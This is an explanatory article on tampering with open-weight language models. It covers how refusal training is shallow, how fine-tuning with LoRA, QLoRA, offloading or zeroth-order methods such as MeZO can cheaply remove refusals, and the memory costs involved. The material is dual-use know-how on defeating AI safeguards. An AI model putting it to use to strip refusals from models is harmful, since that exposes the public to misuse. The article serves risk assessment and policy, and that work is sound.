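# Gradient-free and memory-light fine-tuning and the cost of removing safeguards from open-weight models

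## Open weights, refusal training and what later training can undo

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. People often call such models open source, though most developers publish only the weights, not the training data or code. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap narrowing.

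Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer and train it further. Further training can weaken the model's safeguards, meaning whatever the developer built into the weights to prevent harmful use. The main safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests; another is removing dangerous knowledge. Researchers use "tampering" for any change to a released model that weakens its safeguards, deliberately or not. The hardware, money and skill that tampering requires matter to developers deciding whether to publish weights and to lawmakers deciding which developers to regulate.

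A company that hosts a model on its own servers can screen requests and replies with separate filters, log what customers do, close accounts and quickly replace the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a user with the weights can trivially switch off any external filter, and that nobody can monitor all the copies. They compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model; outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the old one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service, and customers have used it to weaken safeguards, but the host still holds the resulting model and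 can withdraw it.

### Parameters, loss and gradients

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. To produce a reply in ordinary use, the software only has to make a forward pass, pick a token according to the probabilities, add it to the text and repeat.

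Training also requires a measure of error, the loss. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.69, and at certainty zero. For a whole reply y₁, y₂, y₃ … to a prompt x, the losses add up:

L(θ) = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + ln p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

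Here θ stands for all the parameters together. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

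Backpropagation computes every entry of the gradient at once by working back from the loss through the network's layers with the chain rule of calculus. This takes roughly as much arithmetic as two forward passes. Estimating the gradient by nudging one parameter at a time and measuring the change in loss would take eight billion extra forward passes per step for a model with eight billion parameters. However, backpropagation needs memory to store intermediate results from the forward pass, which it reuses in the backward computation.

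Developers first pretrain a model by applying this procedure to trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and applies the same procedure to a much smaller and more specific set of examples, such as a company's past replies to customers. The computation required grows with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a short fine-tuning run needs a tiny fraction of the computation used in pretraining.

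### Why researchers call refusal shallow

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and has no settled tendency to refuse requests. Developers add that tendency later through refusal training, which usually combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on written examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. In preference training, they raise the probability of replies that people, or a model used in their place, rate more highly.

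Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared base models with their refusal-trained versions and found that the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a refusal-trained model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to a test set of 330 harmful requests. Its base model, with no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers forced the base model's replies to begin with a stock refusal phrase, without changing its weights, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from its training text to continue a refusal once it had begun.

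Qi and colleagues also explain why training produces this shortcut. People who write example refusals do not write ones that start to comply and then stop halfway. In preference training, once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings that would be penalized, so training does little to correct the later part of the reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the same shallowness to the way these models write one token at a time, making each new token consistent with the ones before it.

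A model's factual knowledge should survive refusal training if that training mainly changes how a reply starts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this with pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied parts of the model's internal activity from the true statement into its run on the false one, and mapped where this changed the model's answer from false to true. The map shows where the model stores the fact. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from before and after all of Meta's post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. However, the pattern of activity that separates harmful from harmless requests differed between the two versions.

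Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account so far in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They argue that pretraining supplies both the knowledge and an internal representation of harmfulness, and that refusal training only connects that representation to a refusal at the output. They took a model that had lost its refusals and measured at each layer whether it favoured refusing or complying. The refusal signal still rose through the later layers, but the compliance signal had overtaken it. Replacing the final layer's activations with those from the intact model restored 96.9% of the original margin in favour of refusing. These results suggest that the model still registered harm.

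How shallow refusal is depends on how developers train it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach refusal to three base models of eight or nine billion parameters. In two of the models, training on written-out reasoning about why a request is harmful spread the refusal signal more evenly through the layers than the other methods did. Preference training gave the lowest rates of harmful answers overall. Google's Gemma-2-9B, trained this way, answered none of the harmful requests in one test, but it also refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious. No method achieved all three goals of spreading refusal out, preserving general ability and keeping refusal easy to correct. Nguyen and colleagues probed refusal by altering the models' internal activity while they ran, so the results do not show whether more spread-out refusal would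 last longer under further training.

### Three aims and their costs

Someone with a model's weights might want to remove its refusals, recover knowledge that the developer tried to erase, or add a dangerous capability that the model never had. People often refer to all three as "removing safeguards", but they differ greatly in cost.

Removing refusals takes the least training because the model can already produce the answers and only one general habit has to change. That change carries over from a few examples to other requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release to find out what an outsider could do. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while scores on a science benchmark stayed about the same.

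Knowledge erased by unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose some body of knowledge, is harder to recover in principle, though so far less so in practice. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that later training recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method tested, when the knowledge came from pretraining and the unlearned model was still useful for other things. The methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers a reason. After unlearning, internal activity stayed nearly the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only near the output. Refusal training similarly acts in the late layers.

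Fine-tuning is harder when a model never learned the capability, because the training data must supply all of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text on hazardous biology. The models still resisted learning the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, whereas safeguards added after pretraining typically fail within several hundred steps. However, pretraining had used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attempt to undo the filtering, so the experiment gives only a lower bound on the amount of training needed and little evidence about what an adversary who trained for longer could achieve. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information when someone placed it in the prompt.

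Wallace and colleagues also tried to raise the model's capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data, the infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own attempts) and a large compute budget. Even so, the altered model beat o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, by one point on one of the company's internal biology tests and trailed it on the others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the altered model stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both fields.

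In test results, removing a model's refusals is easy to confuse with teaching it something new. The released gpt-oss-120b scored 0.0 on one biology test because it refused to answer. If further training raises such a score, the gain combines the effect of removing refusals with that of any new learning, and only the learning required expensive training.

### Measuring compliance and ability

A tampering study therefore needs to measure both harmful compliance and retained general ability. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers, or a score for how fully it answers them. Another language model usually judges the answers. Researchers tend to measure general ability with a broad exam such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects.

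Guo and colleagues' results show the problem with measuring only compliance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary, harmless instructions and tested it after small and large amounts of this training.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful compliance | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| After 100 harmless examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| After 5,000 harmless examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |

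The two altered models have similar compliance figures, but the one in the last row has lost nearly all the ability that MMLU can detect, since guessing on its four-option questions earns 25%. That model can therefore give little help with the harmful requests it accepts. For this reason, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts tampering as successful only if harmful compliance rises while general ability largely survives. A study that reports compliance alone can overstate the danger and make a crude method look as good as a careful one.

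### Losing safeguards by accident

Nobody in that experiment was training the model to misbehave. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gave the first well-known demonstration that such training can still weaken safeguards. Fine-tuning on a popular set of everyday instructions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Guo and colleagues found a much larger jump, but this does not show that newer models are more fragile, because the two teams trained at different intensities.

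Harmful compliance passed 50% even when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 examples in a harmless dataset that conflicted least with refusal training, which suggests that a few conflicting examples don't explain the loss of refusals. Training on ten examples of proper refusals brought compliance back to zero after the 100-example run. When they froze the original weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, compliance was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. They tested only models with seven and eight billion parameters, so it is unknown how far these results hold for the largest open models.

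### What limits a person who wants to remove safeguards

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts the people who might misuse an open model by skill and equipment. Ordinary users run what others have made, skilled developers have a single machine and public fine-tuning tools, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and a few actors have resources close to those of the model's developer. Running the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and fine-tuning them takes more, which for now keeps most people from altering them. But only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because that person can publish the result for others to use. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already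 fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Anyone with a machine that can run one of these models can download and use it without doing any training.

A lack of memory, computing time, data, skill or the means to run the model could stop someone from removing its safeguards. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining training data is a real barrier. Newer fine-tuning methods may reduce the need for memory most. Zeroth-order, or gradient-free, optimisers use only forward passes, without backpropagation. MeZO, published in 2023, fine-tunes a model in about the memory needed to run it. Evolution strategies score many randomly altered copies of a model and shift the weights towards the better ones. These memory savings matter only to someone who lacks memory but has everything else. The effect of the new methods on safeguard removal therefore depends on which resources people lack and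 which of those the methods reduce.

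## Where the memory goes in fine-tuning, and how adapters and quantisation reduce it

Memory is usually the first resource to run out when fine-tuning a large model. Nearly all the arithmetic happens on graphics processors (GPUs), which have a limited amount of their own fast memory. Nvidia's top consumer card had 24 GB in 2020 and 32 GB in 2025, and its H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 GB. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB just to run, and ordinary training needs eight times that before processing any text.

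### Weights, gradients, optimiser state and activations

Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so 70 billion weights take 140 GB. A forward pass needs little memory beyond that. Training also stores a gradient for each weight, which takes another two bytes.

The largest item belongs to the optimiser. Most fine-tuning replaces the plain gradient step with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square. Leaving out small corrections, each step computes

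m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m/√v

where β₁ and β₂ are constants slightly below one. Averaging smooths out noise between batches of text, and dividing by √v evens out step sizes between parameters with large and small gradients. Training software usually stores m and v as 32-bit numbers, at four bytes each.

Mixed-precision training also keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record small updates. In the usual 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. This master copy accumulates small updates until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weights.

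| Item | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total before activations | 16 | 1,120 GB |

That total would nearly fill the memory of eight H200s. Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Offload*, and Yang and Wen (2026), in *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU*, both count 16 bytes per parameter, but the figure depends on the precision used. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MegaTrain*, omit the master copy and count 12 bytes, or 840 GB for the same model.

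The remaining memory holds activations, the intermediate results that backpropagation reuses, and the amount needed depends on the text as well as the model. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the input the matrix received in the forward pass and the error signal that reaches it in the backward pass, so the software must store every layer's inputs until the backward pass reaches that layer.

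Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 80 layers, and each passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, these activations take up 1.3 MB per token, 1.3 GB for a text of 1,024 tokens and 21 GB for a batch of 16 such texts. Values computed inside the layers add several times more. Gradient checkpointing, a standard remedy, stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Yang and Wen report that it saves over 80% of activation memory and adds about 30% more computation. Zeroth-order methods such as MeZO have no backward pass, so they don't need to store activations for one.

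### How LoRA shrinks the optimiser's share

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual kind of adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each original weight matrix W and training a small correction beside it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. The layer maps an input x to Wx + BAx. Because BA reduces x to r intermediate numbers, it can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

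The Qwen model has weight matrices with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Full fine-tuning trains all 67.1 million entries of such a matrix, while LoRA with r = 16 trains 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Rank-16 adapters on every weight matrix in the layers of a model this size have about 0.2 billion parameters in total.

Training no longer stores gradients, a master copy or running averages for the frozen weights, which removes 980 GB from the example. The adapter still needs all three, but its 0.2 billion parameters take only about 3 GB at 16 bytes each. Hu and colleagues reported a drop in training memory from 1.2 TB to 350 GB for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Their starting figure is about 7 bytes per parameter, so they must have stored or counted the training state differently from the 16-byte convention. The remaining 350 GB is exactly the size of the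 model's weights at 16 bits.

Activations also have to stay in memory, because the gradient for A depends on the layer's input x, and the error signal still has to travel back through all the frozen layers to reach the adapters near the start of the network. LoRA is therefore a first-order method with nearly the same backward pass as full fine-tuning. It saves some arithmetic by replacing the computation of each matrix's own gradient, about a third of a full training step, with a much smaller computation. *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the compute of full fine-tuning.

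### QLoRA: adapters on a compressed model

Once the optimiser's share of the memory is gone, the frozen weights take up most of what remains, and storing them in fewer bits reduces memory use further. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) quantises the model's weights to 4 bits and trains 16-bit adapters on top.

Dettmers and colleagues' method divides the weights into blocks of 64 and records the largest absolute value in each block. It divides every weight in the block by that value and rounds the result to the nearest of 16 fixed levels, so 4 bits are enough to store it. Suppose the largest value is 0.08 and a weight is 0.036. The ratio is 0.45, the nearest level is about 0.441, and multiplying that by 0.08 gives 0.0353. The levels are closer together around zero because trained weights cluster there. The method also quantises the block maxima, which cuts their storage from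 0.5 bits per parameter to about 0.13.

The 4-bit format is only for storage. When a layer runs, the software expands its weights to 16 bits, does the multiplication and discards the expanded copy. The error signal also passes through expanded weights on its way back to the adapters. Training changes only the 16-bit adapters, so small updates aren't lost to rounding, as they would be if applied directly to the 4-bit weights.

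For the 70-billion-parameter example, with checkpointing and one text of 1,024 tokens at a time, the account looks like this:

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 140 GB | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Their gradients and optimiser state | 980 GB | none | none |
| Adapter with its gradients and optimiser state | none | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| Stored activations | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB | 1.3 GB |
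| Approximate total | 1,121 GB | 145 GB | 40 GB |

Measured figures agree well with this. Dettmers and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU. They trained it into a general chatbot in 24 hours. A 33-billion-parameter version took under 12 hours on a consumer card. It needed slightly more than the card's 24 GB, so the software moved optimiser data to the computer's ordinary memory whenever the GPU ran short. The results matched those of 16-bit fine-tuning, though the comparisons with full fine-tuning used models of seven billion parameters or fewer. About 9,000 good conversations also produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a larger but less suitable collection.

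QLoRA is the baseline for judging any newer memory-saving method. A method that avoids backpropagation appears to save over a terabyte compared with full fine-tuning on a model of this size, but it can save only a few gigabytes compared with QLoRA, unless the training texts are long or the batches large enough for activations to take up significant memory.

### Offloading: paying with time instead

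Adapters reduce the data that training has to hold. Offloading keeps all of the data but moves most of it from the GPU to the computer's ordinary memory or solid-state drives. Yuan and colleagues list GPU memory at about $20 per gigabyte, ordinary server memory at about $5 to $12, and drives at about 10 cents. A server can also hold terabytes of ordinary memory, whereas a GPU's capacity is fixed.

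Ren and colleagues established the basic way to split the work between the GPU and the computer's main processor. The GPU runs the forward and backward passes because they involve most of the arithmetic. The gradients, the master copy and Adam's averages go to ordinary memory, and the main processor does the update, which takes few operations per parameter. This let them train a 13-billion-parameter model on one GPU, about ten times the size that fitted without offloading.

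Storing data outside the GPU slows training because the GPU has to wait for it to arrive. A common connection between GPU and computer carries about 26 GB per second, so it needs more than five seconds to deliver the example model's 140 GB of weights. If the weights are stored outside the GPU, each training step needs them twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Offloading for Fine-Tuning LLM on Commodity GPU via Learned Sparse Projectors*, measured how much Ren and colleagues' schedule slowed training on a laptop and a workstation. Steps took between 1.93 and 4.28 times as long as the GPU's own computation. The slowdown was greatest for the larger models, which left room for only small batches.

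Newer systems hide much of the delay by fetching the next layer while the GPU works on the current one. The batch must be large enough to keep the GPU busy during the transfer, which takes the same time however many texts the batch contains. Yang and Wen's system fine-tuned models of up to 24 billion parameters on a PC with 256 GB of ordinary memory and one RTX 4090, a consumer card with 24 GB. It ran at over 95% of the GPU's peak speed. Adding solid-state drives raised the limit on that PC to 90 billion parameters. Moving as much as possible onto drives cut the use of ordinary memory by 60% to 80%, but it also reduced speed by 30% to 50%.

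Yuan and colleagues trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200 with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory. They tested accuracy on school and competition mathematics at 7 and 14 billion parameters, and it matched that of conventional training. On an RTX 3090, the 24 GB consumer card from 2020, a 14-billion-parameter model trained at 341 tokens per second, or about eight hours for ten million tokens. That is far too slow for pretraining but tolerable for many fine-tuning jobs. Someone who wants to change every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model can therefore use one H200 and a large amount of ordinary memory instead of the eight H200s, though training will take longer.

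### When an adapter does as well as full fine-tuning

These memory savings would matter less if adapters learned much worse than full fine-tuning, but Hu and colleagues found that LoRA did as well or better on most of their tests. Later work has identified more precisely when this holds.

Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, searching for the best step size in each case. On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as fast and performed as well, provided the adapters covered all the layers and had enough capacity for the data. Covering the large feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a model's parameters, was especially important, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices. Dettmers and colleagues had also found that adapters needed to cover all the layers. Low-rank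 adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, and those with lower ranks fell behind sooner. In some settings, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help.

Reinforcement learning needs very little capacity. In Thinking Machines' mathematics experiments, the model attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each, and the only feedback on each attempt was whether the answer was right, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information in total. A rank-1 adapter with three million parameters matched full fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model.

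Adapters can fall short of full fine-tuning when a model has to learn a large body of new material. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons, including a 2024 one by Biderman and colleagues on Llama-2-7B. In that comparison, adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning both on instructions and on continued pretraining, in which the model trains on large amounts of further text. Rank 256 closed the gap for instructions only. These results are less favourable to small adapters than Thinking Machines' results, and the amount of data relative to adapter size probably explains much of the difference. Both findings suggest that adapters are better at changing how a model uses what it already knows than at adding a new field of knowledge. Safeguard removal is likewise cheaper when it only changes how the model uses existing knowledge than when it has to add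 new knowledge.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach equal scores while leaving weight matrices with very different structure, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. Studies disagree about side effects. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), models trained with LoRA stay closer to their pretrained knowledge than fully fine-tuned ones do. However, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters with less than 0.5% of the model's parameters on harmless tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines, and saw severe damage to general abilities even after short runs on small datasets. They point out that BA, once multiplied out, can change every entry of W. Small changes to the training procedure nearly eliminated the damage,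 so it is not inherent in adapters, but an adapter with few parameters can still have a large effect on the model.

### Thirteen parameters

Even at rank 1, its minimum, ordinary LoRA trains millions of parameters in a large model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduced TinyLoRA, a variant that can train far fewer. For each weight matrix, TinyLoRA finds the two directions along which the matrix acts most strongly and keeps them fixed. The update only remixes those directions, using a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the coefficients of that sum. Many layers can share the same few coefficients, so the number of trained parameters can fall as low as one.

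Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level maths word problems. They used reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They suggest that training on written solutions makes the model absorb many irrelevant details of wording, whereas a reward carries little information, all of it relevant to the task.

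The headline gain depends partly on how the model is tested before fine-tuning. In another of the paper's evaluations, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters added only 3.6 points. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, the model averaged 40.3% before fine-tuning, 50.1% after training 13 parameters, 53.2% after training 196, and 55.2% after full fine-tuning.

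These results are all from mathematics and may not carry over to other subjects. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best score. If that trend continues, the largest open-weight models would be the easiest to steer with a tiny update.

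Making the update smaller saves little memory, though. In Dettmers and colleagues' breakdown for a seven-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit weights took 5,048 MB and the adapter 26 MB, so removing the adapter entirely would have saved about half a percent. TinyLoRA matters more for methods that work without gradients. Estimating a gradient by changing one parameter at a time is impractical for billions of parameters, but for 13 it takes 13 extra forward passes per step. Morris and colleagues used backpropagation, so their results do not show how well such a search would work.

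### Adapters as files

Because the original weights stay fixed, someone who trains an adapter needs to store and send only A and B. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the saved file from 350 GB to 35 MB by adapting two matrices per layer at low rank. At that size, a hundred customised versions take 354 GB, including the shared model, instead of 35 TB. The rank-16 adapter in the 70-billion-parameter example would be about 0.4 GB. A user can load such a file alongside the original model or add BA to W once, after which the altered model runs as fast as the original.

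Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) say in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* that this convenience has sped up adoption among open-source developers. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that public sites such as Hugging Face host a growing number of ready-made adapters.

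## How zeroth-order fine-tuning works and what it costs

Adapters, quantisation and offloading make backpropagation less demanding, but zeroth-order methods avoid it. Zeroth-order methods run the model forward with slightly different weights and use the difference in loss to estimate how the weights should change. Training then takes little more memory than ordinary use, because it doesn't store gradients, optimiser averages or activations. However, each step gives much less information about how to change the weights, so training takes many more steps.

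### Estimating a gradient from two losses

In 1992 James Spall proposed a way to avoid testing each weight separately. His method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, changes all the weights at once. Each step draws a random vector z with one entry per weight. It measures the loss after adding a small multiple of z to the weights, and again after subtracting the same multiple from the original weights. The estimated gradient is

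ĝ = z × [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε

where ε is the small multiple. The fraction is a single number, the slope of the loss along z. If the loss rises in that direction, the slope is positive and the update θ − ηĝ moves the weights the opposite way. A steeper slope gives a larger move.

For example, if a model has two weights, a and b, and the loss L = a² + 3b², then at a = 2 and b = 1 the loss is 7 and the true gradient is (4, 6). Each entry of z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the first draw is (1, −1). With ε = 0.01, the loss is 6.9804 at (2.01, 0.99) and 7.0204 at (1.99, 1.01). The slope is −0.04/0.02 = −2, so the estimate is −2 × (1, −1) = (−2, 2). With η = 0.05, the weights move to (2.1, 0.9) and the loss falls to 6.84. The first weight moves the wrong way, since a smaller a would lower the loss, but the change in b lowers the loss by more than the change in a raises it.

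A draw of (1, 1) gives a slope of 10 and an estimate of (10, 10). The weights move to (1.5, 0.5), and the loss falls to 3.00. The two remaining draws, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), point in the opposite directions to the first two and give the same estimates. Averaged over all four draws, the estimate is (4, 6), which is the true gradient, but any one estimate can be far off. A step of the same size along the true gradient would bring the loss to 4.71, while the random steps bring it to 4.92 on average. The difference is small with two weights, but with billions of weights, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and a step along it achieves only a tiny part of the possible improvement.

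### MeZO stores a seed instead of the random vector

The obvious way to program SPSA keeps z in memory, which doubles the requirement, because z is as large as the model. For a model with 30 billion parameters, z would take another 60 GB at 16 bits. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, removed this cost with MeZO, short for memory-efficient zeroth-order optimiser. A computer's random numbers come from a fixed calculation that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. MeZO keeps the seed and regenerates z whenever it needs it. One training step goes as follows:

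1. Pick a batch of training examples and a seed.
2. Generate z entry by entry, add ε times each entry to the matching weight, run the batch forward and record the loss.
3. Restart the generator from the same seed, subtract 2ε times each entry, run the same batch forward and record the second loss. The weights are now at θ − εz.
4. Restart the generator and add ε times each entry, which restores the original weights.
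5. Compute the slope from the two losses. Restart the generator once more and subtract η times the slope times each entry from the matching weight.

The method keeps only one copy of the weights in memory. To save time, the software generates z for a whole weight matrix at once, which takes as much extra memory as the largest matrix (0.86 GB for a model with 66 billion parameters).

The seed and the slopes are also a complete record of the training. For a run of 20,000 steps on the 66-billion-parameter model, this record takes up less than 0.1 MB, compared with 38 MB for a LoRA adapter. Anyone who has the original weights can use it to replay the training without the training data or any forward passes.

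Since MeZO uses only the value of the loss, it can train on a score that has no useful gradient, such as accuracy. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so the gradient of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. On a question-answering test, Malladi and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model directly on F1, which measures how well its answers overlap with the correct ones. The score rose from 46.2 to 78.5, though training on the ordinary loss reached 84.7. Evolution strategies also need only the value of a score, so they can train models on rewards.

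### Why the number of parameters may matter less than theory suggested

Classical theory predicts that zeroth-order methods should be hopeless for large models. In the two-weight example, the squared length of the true gradient is 4² + 6² = 52. The two possible estimates have squared lengths of 8 and 200, which average 104, exactly twice as much. In general, with d weights, the estimate's average squared length is d times the gradient's. For a step of size η, the expected change in the loss is at most

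−η‖∇L‖² + ½η²ℓ E‖ĝ‖²

where ‖∇L‖² is the squared length of the gradient, E‖ĝ‖² is the average squared length of the estimate, and ℓ is the sharpest curvature of the loss in any direction. The first term is progress, and the second is the damage from overshooting where the loss curves upwards. When the second term grows d-fold, η has to shrink d-fold to keep the damage below the progress, and each step then achieves a d-th as much. By this reasoning, a model with 13 billion weights would need 13 billion times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. Results of this kind go back at least to a 1983 book by Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin.

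Malladi and colleagues reply that this bound treats the loss as if it curved equally sharply in every direction. Overshooting does little harm where the loss is nearly flat. They describe the curvature by its effective rank:

r = (sum of the curvatures in all independent directions) / (largest curvature)

Malladi and colleagues prove that if the curvature around the current weights has an effective rank of at most r, the slowdown relative to gradient descent is proportional to r and does not depend on the number of weights. Suppose a model has a billion weights, with a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and one ten-millionth in all the others. The curvatures sum to about 200 and the largest is 1, so their ratio, the effective rank, is about 200. A random vector spreads almost evenly over the billion directions, so nearly all of it falls where the loss is almost flat.

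They could not check this assumption directly, because measuring the effective rank of a large language model took too much computation. They cite earlier findings that trained networks have high curvature in a few directions and almost none in most others, and that fine-tuning can succeed while moving the weights in fewer than 200 independent directions. Their own indirect evidence is that MeZO trained a small adapter and the whole of RoBERTa-large, which has 350 million parameters, at about the same rate over the first 5,000 steps. The adapter should have learned much faster if the number of trained parameters set the speed. A smaller adapter would therefore speed up this kind of search only if it had fewer parameters than the effective rank. The 13-parameter updates of Morris and colleagues might be small enough.

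The theory also assumes that the fine-tuning task resembles something the model has already learned. Malladi and colleagues met this condition by putting each example into a prompt. To train a model to judge film reviews, they followed each review with "It was" and had the model choose between "great" and "terrible". RoBERTa-large reached 89.6% accuracy with the prompt and 51.9% without it, barely better than guessing. On a task with three possible answers, removing the prompt lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 34.8%, also close to chance. In these tests, MeZO drew out abilities the model already had from pretraining, so the results are weak evidence that it could teach a model a new subject.

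### The experiments of 2023

Malladi and colleagues ran their main experiments on OPT, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2022. They used Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. On one A100, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion parameters, while Adam could fully fine-tune one with 2.7 billion. They also used MeZO to train a 66-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, but did not fully fine-tune the two largest models for comparison.

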